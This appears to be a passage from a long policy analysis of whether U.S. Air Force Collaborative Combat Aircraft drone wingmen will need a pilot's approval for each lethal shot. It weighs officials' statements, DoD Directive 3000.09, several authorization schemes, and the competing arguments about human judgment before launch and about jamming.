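The earliest detailed statements come from a Pentagon press roundtable in November 2022, before the Air Force had chosen anyone to build the aircraft. Major General Scott Jobe, then director of plans, programs and requirements at Air Combat Command, promised a "human on the loop for the foreseeable future", according to DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*. Taken literally, that means a person only supervises. But he soon changed it to "in or on the loop", and in his example a pilot targets a particular track and tells the CCA to engage it, as if the drone were an extension of the fighter's own weapons bay. This example, in which the pilot approves a particular target, is probably a better guide to what he meant than the phrase.

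Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, then director of plans at Air Force headquarters, said more plainly that "there will be a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane" if the effects are lethal. This is close to requiring approval of every shot, although one consent might cover several weapons. Jobe added that a person might also have to approve some non-kinetic attacks, such as electronic warfare or cyberattacks, because one that went wrong could do as much harm as a missile.

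Jobe limited his claims to the near term. He expected a pilot to approve attacks with a button or a mark on a screen "at least early on". The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say (Updated)* quotes him as seeing no path "right now" to a more independent CCA that would be effective and respect American values and the law of armed conflict.

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force until January 2025, promised less. At a defense forum in December 2023 he said, "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose", and allowed only for people to watch over the AI. In May 2024 Defense One (2024) quoted him as saying that the service would try very hard to implement the rules but "won't always be perfect about that". By July he was telling reporters that "meaningful human control of the application of force" was Air Force policy and would remain so (Breaking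 Defense, *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?*, 2024). That phrase does not come from the directive, and Kendall did not say that it meant approving each shot. He thought it left "a lot of gray space" about how sure someone must be that a target is a threat, and he worried most about accountability.

The Air Force's promises became firmer in 2026, when the aircraft began to carry missiles. In February it announced flights with inert weapons and stated, in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, that "a human retains authority over weapons release decisions". The statement applies only to development and testing, and "authority" could mean either approving each release or being able to veto it.

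Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, deputy chief of the Air Combat Command division that manages these aircraft, described the operator's role at an aerospace conference in San Diego before the July missile firing. According to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026), he said software may identify threats and recommend engagements, but operators still confirm that the target is hostile and authorize the release. Most of the other statements are about the decision to fire, but Borger's also gives a person a role in identifying the target, where a mistake is most likely to kill the wrong people.

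The Air Force made its strongest promise in July, in its press release on the first missile firing. It stated that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the human operator, who alone decides on weapons release, "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". The promise requires human approval of every shot and is not limited to the test phase. It is an institutional statement from the public affairs office of the Secretary of the Air Force. General White's remark about autonomy within "pilot-defined parameters" appears in the same press release. It is consistent with the promise only if "employ" means deciding to shoot in the promise and carrying out the shot in his remark.

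#### The Pentagon's statement that a human is "always in the loop"

In June 2026, after President Trump had ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, an unnamed Defense Department official said in a statement to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that department policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also said the directive's position is that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use.

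The Air Force view sounds as if a person will approve every shot across the whole military, but DoD Directive 3000.09 does not support that. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop," and it lays out how officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. Breaking Defense had pointed out two years earlier that Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop.

The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the system on. That claim is easier to defend, but by that standard a pilot would be "in the loop" for a missile launched 20 minutes after the pilot last touched the controls. The official also did not define "critical operational decisions". The last part of the statement, on responsibility, is closest to the directive, which requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance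 with the law of war.

### Four ways to authorize a shot

A pilot could authorize lethal shots in at least four ways. Officials have described two, consent to each shot and "live, live, die". The directive's category of specific target groups suggests a third, and White's phrase about parameters could cover the fourth, standing permission. The Air Force does not appear to have published a procedure for any of them, so the table's durations and methods of withdrawal are inferred from how each would have to work.

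| Scheme | What the pilot sees | What the pilot approves | How long approval lasts | How the pilot withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each shot | One track and a proposed shot | One missile at one aircraft | Seconds, until launch or until the chance passes | Cancels before release |
| "Live, live, die" | Several tracks, each waiting for a mark | An attack on each aircraft marked "die" | Until that aircraft goes down, the software loses the track or the mark changes | Changes the mark to "live" |
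| Target group | A formation | An attack on every aircraft in it | Until the formation is gone or no longer recognizable | Cancels the order or removes one aircraft from it |
| Standing permission | A box on a map and a clock, perhaps with no aircraft in the box | An attack on anything of a given description that appears there | Until the clock runs out | Recalls the CCA or shrinks the box |

The operator can order a shot, or the software can request permission to take it. In the July firing, the operator ordered the attack and the aircraft carried it out. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who runs a test division at Eglin, used the second method with XQ-58 drones. His team required the software to request permission before each simulated shot, even when it had learned its tactics by trial and error instead of following written rules, Aerospace America reported.

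Under this approach, an F-22's CCA would maneuver into position, show the pilot the track it had selected to attack, and wait for approval. That approval would have to expire quickly, because permission the software could save for later would be broader than what the pilot gave. After a miss, the CCA would need new approval to shoot again. If the pilot were busy or the radio failed, the CCA would not shoot, and the target might escape or shoot first.

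Kunkel's "live, live, die" idea moves the decision earlier. For example, a pilot who sees three tracks on a tablet might mark two "live" and the third "die", and the software attaches each mark to its track. The CCA can then choose when and from where to fire at the third aircraft, without further authorization. It is unclear from Kunkel's remark, as DefenseScoop reported it, how many missiles the CCA may fire. But "die" describes an outcome, so the natural reading is that the CCA may keep shooting until the aircraft goes down.

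A pilot who recognizes a friendly jet can protect it by marking it "live" once, whereas a system that asks about every shot might propose the same jet repeatedly until a tired pilot says yes. But a fourth aircraft that arrives later has no mark, so the scheme works as promised only if the software treats unmarked aircraft as "live". The marks also depend on accurate tracking. When two jets fly close together and then separate, the software may confuse them and put the "die" mark on the aircraft the pilot meant to spare.

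With a target group, the pilot selects a whole formation, and software then divides the targets among the CCAs and decides the order of attack. The pilot judges the formation by where it came from and how it is behaving. That may be enough if a radar aircraft watched every jet in it take off from an enemy base, but it is a weaker safeguard if the software has included a nearby aircraft that doesn't belong. As in the two schemes above, a person selects the targets, so the CCA stays semi-autonomous.

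Under standing permission, the pilot, or a commander before takeoff, approves a situation rather than an individual shot. The person may know, for example, that no friendly or civilian aircraft should enter the engagement area before a quarter past the hour. The permission expires at the set time even if the radio has failed, but ending it early requires a message to reach the aircraft. Because software selects the targets, this scheme needs senior review unless it is defensive or has a waiver. It is also very hard to reconcile with the July promise that a human alone decides on each release.

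Officials have not said what happens if a CCA loses its link after receiving a "die" mark or an order to attack a formation. If the operator is to keep command and control "at all times", the aircraft should hold its fire, since nobody could call it off. A designer who cared more about winning the fight would let it shoot because a person had already chosen the target.

### The cockpit controls and the draft manuals

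Much more is public about the control device in the cockpit than about what it displays before a CCA shoots. In 2022 the generals at the roundtable expected the controls to be a tablet or buttons rather than a stick and throttle. The Air Force later asked for money to start fitting F-22s with tablet controls in fiscal 2026, according to The War Zone's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control 'Fighter Drone' Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. General Atomics worked with Lockheed Martin and the electronics company L3Harris on the October 2025 flight with an MQ-20, and its press release described the tablet as a tool for "command and control", according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). That phrase could include weapons or refer only to flying.

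In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a real CCA for the first time. The pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Such a directive might be "patrol over there" or "deal with those two". The quoted wording does not show whether the software requested the pilot's approval before taking a simulated shot, which would matter for a directive like the second.

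Pilots' display preferences seem to change with practice, according to three officials who spoke at an Air Force symposium in February 2026 (Cantwell 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*). At first, pilots wanted as much information and as detailed control as possible. After many repetitions, especially in simulators, they asked for less data, which also reduced the mental effort. The officials want the controls to feel like a smartphone. This is sensible for flying the aircraft, but when a pilot is deciding whether to authorize a shot, the data they have learned to do without might include a reason to refuse, such as a weak identification or a second sensor that disagrees.

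Major Greg Search, a test pilot and the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, is the most informative public source on the CCA flying manuals. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) says that Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes and that he has reviewed them. Air Force manuals for a type of aircraft usually cover training, evaluation and operating procedures, in that order, and these presumably do too. The drafts are not public. If they contain rules for consent, such as the words a pilot must use or how long consent lasts, the volume on operating procedures would be a natural place for them, although the service may keep such details in classified tactics manuals.

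Search, writing in a personal capacity, thinks current guidance has a large gap. Existing manuals and directives teach operators to approve or veto actions that follow from pre-programmed rules, but not to tell whether a surprising action by the software is a clever move or an error. He met a simple version of this problem during the first live flight of the program's autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The software had to hold an altitude and a speed inside an area on a map, and it made an inappropriate turn. With an expert on call and no enemy to worry about, he overrode it with a heading the team had planned beforehand.

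He proposes a manual that would apply to every aircraft with this kind of software. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, express the risk as a probability, and raise the rating when the operator has little attention to spare. Simulators could map where the software is reliable. A pilot who receives a request to fire could then know, for instance, that the software is much worse at identifying aircraft that fly close together. The pilot would then have better information for the decision than a general impression of the machine.

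Search, who has probably thought hardest about giving CCAs autonomy, expects that software could one day control a CCA from engine start until it returns to base, except for target selection and weapon employment. Even for him the exception is not absolute, since he lists the timing of weapon release among the tasks on which to rate the software. This is consistent with the directive, which lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon choose that timing. But a pilot who approves a target without approving the moment of release has not quite authorized "each shot".

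### The case for a person at every shot

Kendall, a former human rights lawyer, took the accountability argument most seriously. He asked who would be responsible if a CCA killed people it should not have: the person who used the weapon, the designer, the tester or someone in the chain of command. He had no answer in 2024, and each of those people could plausibly blame another. When a particular pilot has approved an attack on a particular aircraft, investigators can start with that decision. They can find out what the display showed, what the pilot knew from other sources, and whether a careful pilot would have refused.

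Requiring a pilot's consent may only shift the blame to the pilot. If the software labels an airliner a bomber and nothing on the screen suggests otherwise, the pilot's approval won't catch the error. The case for requiring consent therefore depends on the pilot having enough information and time to disagree, and on being able to reconstruct the software's role afterward. McMullen wants to question the software after a mission as instructors question pilots, and the commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, wants debriefing tools that explain in "pilot language" what the software did and why.

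The law of war provides another reason, which would apply even if nobody ever faced an inquiry. It requires people to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and call off an attack when they learn that the target is wrong. *Compliance by Design I*, from the Lieber Institute, a West Point center that studies the law of war, describes Anduril's Lattice software as a practical way to meet these duties because it breaks an operator's intent into tasks and proposes actions, but does not authorize or execute lethal force by itself. The institute calls this a "human-on-the-loop" design, although software that can only propose actions needs a person's approval, which most people would call "in the loop".

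The legal judgment is often simpler in air combat than on the ground, because there are few civilians at 40,000 feet and most of them are in airliners on known routes. But Kendall's "gray space" question of how certain one must be before committing a weapon has no technical answer, because it depends on how much is at stake if the target escapes and how many friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. A service can set thresholds in advance, but a person deciding at the moment of the shot can notice when a threshold doesn't fit the situation.

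Pilots have a personal interest in who authorizes each shot, because the CCAs will fly ahead of crewed jets and among other formations, where a mistaken shot could easily hit someone in the pilot's own squadron. The pilot may also know which friendly aircraft are late returning. But human authorization does not guarantee that the target is hostile. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew close enough to see two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone who sees only the software's label for a track dozens of kilometers away has even less information to judge by.

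Another argument for requiring human authorization is that pilots may leave CCAs out of the fight if they don't trust them. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argued in a 2022 report that a CCA's effectiveness will depend more on how well it teams with people than on its weapons and sensors. Losey (2022) writes in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* that pilots must be able to rely on the software and keep control of the aircraft in chaotic battles. A pilot who knows that the CCA cannot shoot without permission has one less thing to fear from it. But this argument may weaken as pilots gain confidence in the aircraft. If they ask for less detailed control, they could also ask to stop approving each shot, and a squadron might well question the requirement after a CCA has made a few hundred correct proposals.

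The promise also looks fairly easy to keep for the first aircraft, because they carry few weapons. Trevithick reported that the YFQ-44A has two attachment points for weapons, one under each wing. If each holds one missile, two of these aircraft would need four approvals to fire everything they carry. The software might make more requests than that, since a pilot will refuse some, and it is unclear whether a pilot in a dogfight can judge even four properly. But the Air Force can leave the decision to a pilot without asking that pilot to approve dozens of shots a minute.

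### How firm the promise is

All of these statements describe an intention, which the Air Force can change without asking anyone. Officials put time limits on several of them, with the phrases "for the foreseeable future", "at least early on" and "throughout development and testing". The July version has no such limit, but it is a paragraph in a press release. Unlike a regulation, which would bind the next chief of staff until someone formally changed it, a press release binds nobody, and departing from it would at most embarrass the Air Force.

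Under the directive, the Air Force could not adopt standing permission for offensive shots without senior review or a waiver. But the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. The Air Force could begin with approval of each missile, move to "live, live, die" and then to approval of whole formations, and the CCA would remain semi-autonomous throughout. Such a gradual change is the most likely way for the promise to weaken, and it would require neither approval from a senior official outside the service nor a waiver notice to Congress.

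The Air Force could let one approval cover several launches without contradicting what its officials have said. A pilot who approves an attack on a formation of four aircraft has consented to weapons coming off an airplane, in Kunkel's words, and could be said to have decided on every release that follows. If two CCAs then fire one missile at each of the four, that decision has covered four launches, some perhaps minutes later and against aircraft that have since turned for home. Whether that is good enough is debatable, but it is much less than most people would understand by a person authorizing each lethal shot.

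Descriptions of the software also suggest that the pilot's role is small. FlightGlobal (2026) reported that Shield AI's Hivemind will be responsible on the YFQ-44A for tactical tasks "like targeting and air-to-air weapons employment". This is compatible with human consent if a pilot approves the shot at some point during those tasks. The Air Force could settle most of the doubt by publishing how many missiles one approval covers, when it expires, whether a second shot needs a second approval, and what the aircraft does if it loses contact in between. Only the last of these might help an enemy much.

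This month's Exercise Emerald Flag could provide some of the answers. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Air Force would "provide limited details" after the exercise but would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes in advance (*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

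## The view that human judgment can be exercised before launch

The Air Force has promised that a person will decide on every weapons release by a CCA. People who wrote or defend Directive 3000.09 think the human decision can come much earlier. In their view, a commander exercises judgment by launching a weapon if the commander understands how it behaves, what it will attack and who else is likely to be in the area. This holds even if the weapon later attacks an aircraft that nobody had detected at launch.

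In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) makes the most direct case for this view. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, and he says it intentionally omits the phrase "human in the loop." He writes that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and requires an informed human decision before the use of force. He suggests dropping the "loop" phrases for autonomous weapons because they imply continuous human oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for which the United States promised a human in the loop in a 2022 policy review.

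Horowitz complains that senior officials keep misdescribing the policy. For example, a senior Air Force official, presumably Frank Kendall, spoke of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots uses and the U.S. government has consistently opposed.

Horowitz writes that a pilot will still oversee the first CCAs' use of force. He also considers a harder case, in which a second-generation CCA is authorized to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. Tests have shown that its software identifies those bombers accurately. A commander authorizes the use of force and sends the aircraft on a specific mission, and it fires at bombers as it identifies them. Nobody approves the individual shots, but Horowitz counts the commander's order as the human judgment and holds the commander accountable for the result. This CCA would also need senior review because it would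 select its own targets on the offensive.

### What American officials mean by "appropriate"

The United States has explained the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" mostly in Geneva, where governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Meier (2016), speaking for the American delegation in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, said that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use. He preferred the phrase to "meaningful human control" for that reason.

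*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the same talks, gives a fuller explanation. It describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of a single weapon. For a CCA, this could mean that software decides which aircraft shoots while a person decides whether the target is hostile. A commander might also give the software more freedom over empty ocean than near an airline route.

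The same officials distinguished judgment from control. An operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise little judgment if they press a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Automation, however, can give people more time to think, or carry out their intentions better than they could themselves. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over a jet about to hit the ground, as the pilot would want, and returns control a few seconds later, once the danger has passed.

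A tired F-22 pilot who approves every request from two CCAs is in the loop, but may contribute less judgment than a commander who spent an hour before takeoff working out where the enemy's bombers would be and which civilian flights might pass nearby. This is a serious objection to relying on approval of each shot, but it doesn't show that the commander's judgment is enough. The pilot can at least respond to the situation at the moment of launch, while the commander has to predict it.

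The Congressional Research Service (2026) summarizes the directive's standard as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The US government still holds this position. At a session in March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" in a draft text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). More than 70 states at the session supported a binding standard requiring some form of human control.

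### What a commander would have to know

*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed conditions for using weapons that attack targets the operator did not know about when activating them. A commander can send such a weapon into an area that is itself a military objective. The United States had earlier given the example of an enemy headquarters complex, which an army could also shell with artillery. Or the commander can intend the weapon to attack only military objectives, if it identifies them reliably enough. The 2020 paper's example is an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles fired at the vehicle that carries it.

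A CCA that hunts other aircraft would have to meet the reliability condition. Its assigned airspace contains no targets until something flies in, and that could be an airliner. A projectile heading for a tank is almost always a fair target, but aircraft are more varied, and size may not distinguish them. China's H-6 bomber, for example, is roughly as big as an Airbus A320. Horowitz argues that autonomy is easiest to justify on a "clean" battlefield, and that software could more plausibly identify enemy ships and planes than individual combatants. This seems right, but how clean the airspace is depends on the day and the route.

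The United States also listed factors that should inform a commander's estimate of civilian harm, including who might be in the area while the weapon operates, how well its software performs and how many real targets it is likely to meet. The number of real targets can change the decision even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software mistakes one in a thousand harmless aircraft for a bomber. A commander who expects ten bombers and ten harmless aircraft can almost ignore this error, but one who expects a single bomber and a thousand harmless aircraft should expect about as many wrong shots as right ones.

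The facts can also change after the commander has given the order. The United States gave the example of a ceasefire reached between the authorization and the attack. Under the directive, even an attack on an authorized target could then be an "unintended engagement". A ceasefire is very unlikely to start during a missile's flight of a minute or so, but it could well start during a two-hour patrol, and a CCA without a working radio would not receive the news. Any case for judgment before launch therefore depends heavily on the directive's limits on time and area, which determine how far ahead the commander has to predict.

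### The argument from weapons already in service

Armed forces have long relied on judgment before launch. A pilot who fires an AIM-120 has little or no control over it once the missile's own radar has taken over, so the pilot must exercise judgment when deciding to launch. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States argued that countries have for decades used weapons that lock on after launch, as well as the Aegis and Patriot defense systems, without legal controversy.

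Horowitz extends the argument to a future air-to-air missile in a fight without working communications. A commander has authorized the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. The missile then turns on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to look for a target, and attacks what it identifies. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz sees the same human decisions here as with an AIM-120 and says the difference is a smarter seeker.

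A pilot who fires an AIM-120 normally has a particular aircraft in mind. Horowitz does not specify whether his operator does, so the difference between them may be larger still. If the operator has chosen only a type of aircraft for the missile to look for, the directive would treat the missile as autonomous.

A better precedent for a CCA that searches for bombers is a weapon that searches for a category of target. The United States cited the HARM, a missile that homes in on radars, and the SMArt 155, an artillery shell whose submunitions search for armored vehicles. US officials argued that these weapons do not replace human decisions, because they carry out the intentions of the people who fire them. Just Security mentions the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It can circle for hours waiting for a radar to transmit,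 so it resembles a patrolling CCA more than an ordinary missile does. But a bomber may transmit nothing, so a CCA could lack the kind of distinctive signal that an air-defense radar gives off.

Horowitz cites the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980, as a precedent for autonomous force. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to automatic when there are too many incoming threats for a person to handle. The sailor exercises judgment in deciding to switch modes, which supports his claim that people can exercise judgment without approving each shot. However, the Phalanx covers only the airspace close to the ship, and the sailor remains there and can turn it off.

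American officials have drawn different conclusions from these weapons. In 2016 Meier told the Geneva meeting that homing munitions, Patriot and Aegis were not "lethal autonomous weapons", which he treated as a future technology. In 2024 the United States cited them as precedents for weapons that select and engage targets, but added that relying on a weapon to do this makes it "fundamentally different from other weapons". These positions are compatible if the same law applies to every weapon but designers of autonomous ones have to settle more targeting questions in advance. But a government that considers autonomous weapons fundamentally different can't rely on the history of homing missiles alone to show that human judgment can be exercised before launch.

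That history also includes serious mistakes. The 2018 American paper cites studies of Patriot batteries that accidentally shot down friendly aircraft, and concludes from them that operator error is often the cause and that better training could prevent it. This somewhat supports the case for judgment before launch, since training happens beforehand. It is also a warning, because the Patriot crews were present and still did not prevent the shots.

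### Where a wingman differs from a missile

A CCA can search for much longer than a missile and over a much larger area. Suppose a missile's radar detects targets up to 15 kilometers ahead, in a cone 20 degrees wide, for the last 15 seconds of flight. It covers about 40 square kilometers at any moment, and an airliner flying at 900 kilometers an hour moves less than 4 kilometers in that time. A CCA that flies at the same speed for an hour and searches 50 kilometers to each side covers about 90,000 square kilometers, nearly the area of Portugal. In that hour, the airliner could fly the full length of the search area. These are round numbers for illustration, but the difference is so large that more accurate ones would not eliminate it.

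What a pilot knows when launching a missile is likely to remain true until its flight ends, whereas a commander launching a CCA needs to forecast all the traffic in a large area for an hour. The commander can make that forecast easier by choosing a smaller area, a shorter time or a place that civilian aircraft have been warned to avoid. If the area is small enough and the time short enough, the CCA becomes quite like a missile. The analogy weakens as the area and time increase, and the directive does not specify where it stops working.

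A CCA can also carry several weapons, so a fault in its recognition software could cause repeated mistakes, whereas the same fault in a single missile would cause only one. A second CCA running the same software would probably make the same mistake. One order from a commander could therefore lead to several shots at the wrong targets before anyone noticed a pattern. An order might limit this risk by allowing only one engagement before the aircraft must report, but the directive does not require such a limit.

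The ability to return makes a CCA safer than a missile in one respect. A missile is used up whether or not it finds the right target, but a CCA that has not clearly identified a target can hold its fire and bring its weapons home. Its designers can therefore set a higher threshold for shooting. However, crews can also rearm the aircraft and send it out again, perhaps several times a day, and the commander may give less thought to the decision about the tenth flight than to the first.

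The main weakness of the homing-missile analogy is that a person can often intervene after a CCA launches. People accept that nobody approves a missile's final choice of target partly because there is no time to do so. On an hour-long patrol, a CCA's operator may have plenty of time to approve the choice by radio. Under draft rules that the United States described in 2024, whether it is lawful to rely on autonomous functions may depend on the available alternatives and the urgency of the situation. The United States also lists monitoring a weapon in operation as a possible precaution. By this reasoning, a commander who could have had a pilot check the target has a weaker case for relying on an order given an hour earlier. The homing-missile argument applies best when a CCA has lost contact or has only seconds to act.

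### Whether any weapon could fail the standard

Critics object that no weapon can fail a standard that sets no minimum level of human judgment. If the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the setting, the Pentagon can call almost any level appropriate. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program that follows the Geneva talks, complained in 2016 that it was unclear how much human judgment the United States thought an individual attack required. Human Rights Watch regretted that the 2023 revision left the ambiguity in place. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could facilitate the development of autonomous weapons instead of controlling it.

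People who have written at length about the standard disagree about what it requires. The Lieber Institute article interprets it as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. Horowitz's missile would fail that test because nobody can overrule it after launch, but he thinks it meets the directive's standard. If a former official and two outside scholars can interpret the standard in ways that give opposite answers about the same missile, a program manager could probably choose the more convenient interpretation.

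The article also cites Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza, where operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each proposed target. It warns that a flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive", and suggests minimum review protocols and stricter control requirements for high-risk functions. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would add language about supervising, intervening in or terminating the use of force.

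Defenders reply that other parts of the system set the limits. The United States says senior review assesses a particular weapon together with its planned use, so officials could approve a CCA for one setting and not another. Its 2024 submission also cites realistic testing and commanders' responsibility.

Some designs would clearly fail the standard. A CCA with orders to attack any bomber, anywhere, until it ran out of fuel would break the rule on time and area. So would one that could not recognize the edge of its assigned area. If nobody had tested how often the software confuses bombers with airliners, a commander could not claim to know how the weapon behaves. If pilots in a trial approved every request in half a second, their approvals would fit the American government's example of control without judgment. The critics' claim is therefore too strong, but they are right that the directive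 sets no minimum time, distance or accuracy. Outsiders also can't check how strictly officials apply the standard, because the Pentagon does not publish the results of its reviews.

Command responsibility is a weaker limit than it may seem. The United States wrote in 2020 that the law judges a decision by the information available at the time, and that accidental harm from a malfunction does not in itself violate the law of war. If a commander sends out a well-tested CCA in good faith and it shoots down an airliner because of a software fault, the commander is responsible for having sent it but may have broken no law. The United States would be answerable for any violation of its international obligations, and the Air Force could still remove the commander or ground the aircraft. The prospect of an inquiry should make commanders more careful about what they authorize, but it can't give them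 more information on which to base that decision.

### Two proposals to repair the definitions

In a July 2026 Just Security article, Noah Tan asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a "specific target group" has to be, a term that judgment before launch depends on. His concern is partly about responsibility. In his example of a scattered tank formation, it would be unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike. He wants the Pentagon to address such cases in the definition without overhauling the directive.

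CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes a larger change. It would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. Bondar and Mande argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that delivers the force, although the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets may be making the decision. They want the directive to cover such software, but they also want the United States to build it faster, having seen how Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors.

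The proposals differ most clearly when a CCA takes its targets from other aircraft. Suppose a controller on a radar plane selects a flight of four enemy fighters. The network passes their tracks to a CCA 200 kilometers away, which arrives ten minutes later and finds three fighters where it expected four, and another two nearby. Tan's question is whether any of these are still the aircraft the controller selected. Continuous tracking would again be a sensible test, but here the track may have passed from one aircraft's radar to another's, so the software would also need to confirm that both radars were following the same fighter. Tan does not propose this test, but his clarification would need this kind of detail.

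In a different case, software on the network, rather than a controller, labels four tracks hostile and assigns them to the CCA, which is programmed to attack only the targets it receives. Under the CSIS definition, that software would be part of the autonomous weapon system, or an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon therefore could not approve the aircraft without considering the software, even though the CCA alone might be called semi-autonomous because it does not select targets. A tighter definition of a target group would not solve this problem, since the four tracks might form a discrete group that no person had chosen.

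The current directive may already cover the second case. A semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to select the target, and software does not count as an operator. The Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system also includes related equipment, so it could include the network. The CSIS change would make this explicit, which would be useful if a program office argued otherwise. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader than their formal definition, and could include software that only merges radar tracks or recommends where to patrol.

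Neither proposal specifies how much a commander must know before launch, and networked targeting makes that harder to determine. A commander can learn how one CCA behaves with one set of sensors. But during a mission, an F-35 might replace a radar plane, and the CCA might start receiving tracks from software that was never tested with its own. Tan anticipates this when he suggests that autonomy may come to lie in a mesh of connected platforms more than in any single weapon. For judgment before launch to work with such a mesh, the commander would need to know which combinations had passed their tests, and the CCA would have to reject targets from any other combination or require a person's approval before engaging them.

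## The view that jamming and faster enemies will force humans out

The case for deciding before launch is strongest when a CCA has lost contact or has only seconds to act. A number of officers, former officials and analysts expect both conditions to become normal in a war against a capable enemy. They conclude that people will stop approving individual shots, whatever the Air Force has promised. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

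1. An enemy will cut or degrade the link between a CCA and the people directing it.
2. An enemy that lets machines decide will shoot sooner than a force whose pilots decide.
3. A force that waits for human approval will therefore lose.
4. Armed forces will not accept losing, so people will leave the decision, whatever policy says today.

The first two premises describe separate problems. Jamming can isolate a CCA even if the enemy is slow, but then the Air Force only has to decide what an isolated aircraft may do. A faster enemy would affect every CCA in the fight, even with perfect radio contact. Someone who accepts only the premise about jamming can still want a pilot to approve every shot while the link works.

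Good evidence supports that premise. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, expect China to disrupt, deny and degrade the data that American air operations depend on. In Ukraine, electronic warfare already cuts the links between operators and their drones. But many drones that keep flying after losing their link are finishing an attack on a target that an operator had picked, which would make them semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Jamming there has removed people mostly from steering and less from choosing targets. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes a less visible change in the same war, in which human approval remains in name, but there are more targets than any operator can review.

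The premise about waiting depends on how long the wait is. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defenses. In five seconds, two jets flying toward each other, each at 900 kilometers an hour, get 2.5 kilometers closer. That could decide a dogfight, but it is a small part of the distance when a jet fires the first missile from dozens of kilometers away.

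### Who recommends it and who only predicts it

Frank Kendall has been making versions of this argument for about a decade. As the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, he warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries did not, according to a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Army leaders answered that robots without human control would shoot civilians. In a December 2023 speech against keeping a human in the loop, Kendall extended his warning to supervisors, saying that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose", as the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* reported. If Kendall is right, a human veto is as much of a disadvantage as human approval, and a supervisor is there mainly to observe.

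By July 2026, Kendall had left office and was recommending the change, provided that AI first becomes better than a person at deciding whom to kill. At that point, he said, "let the AI do it", according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). He wants testing to establish this first, and he wants the machine to start out better than a person at their best. His argument is about accuracy, so it would apply even against a slow enemy. His own evidence is a flight in an AI-controlled F-16, which he thought matched an experienced pilot in another jet. The flying was impressive, but it doesn't show whether the software can tell a bomber from an airliner.

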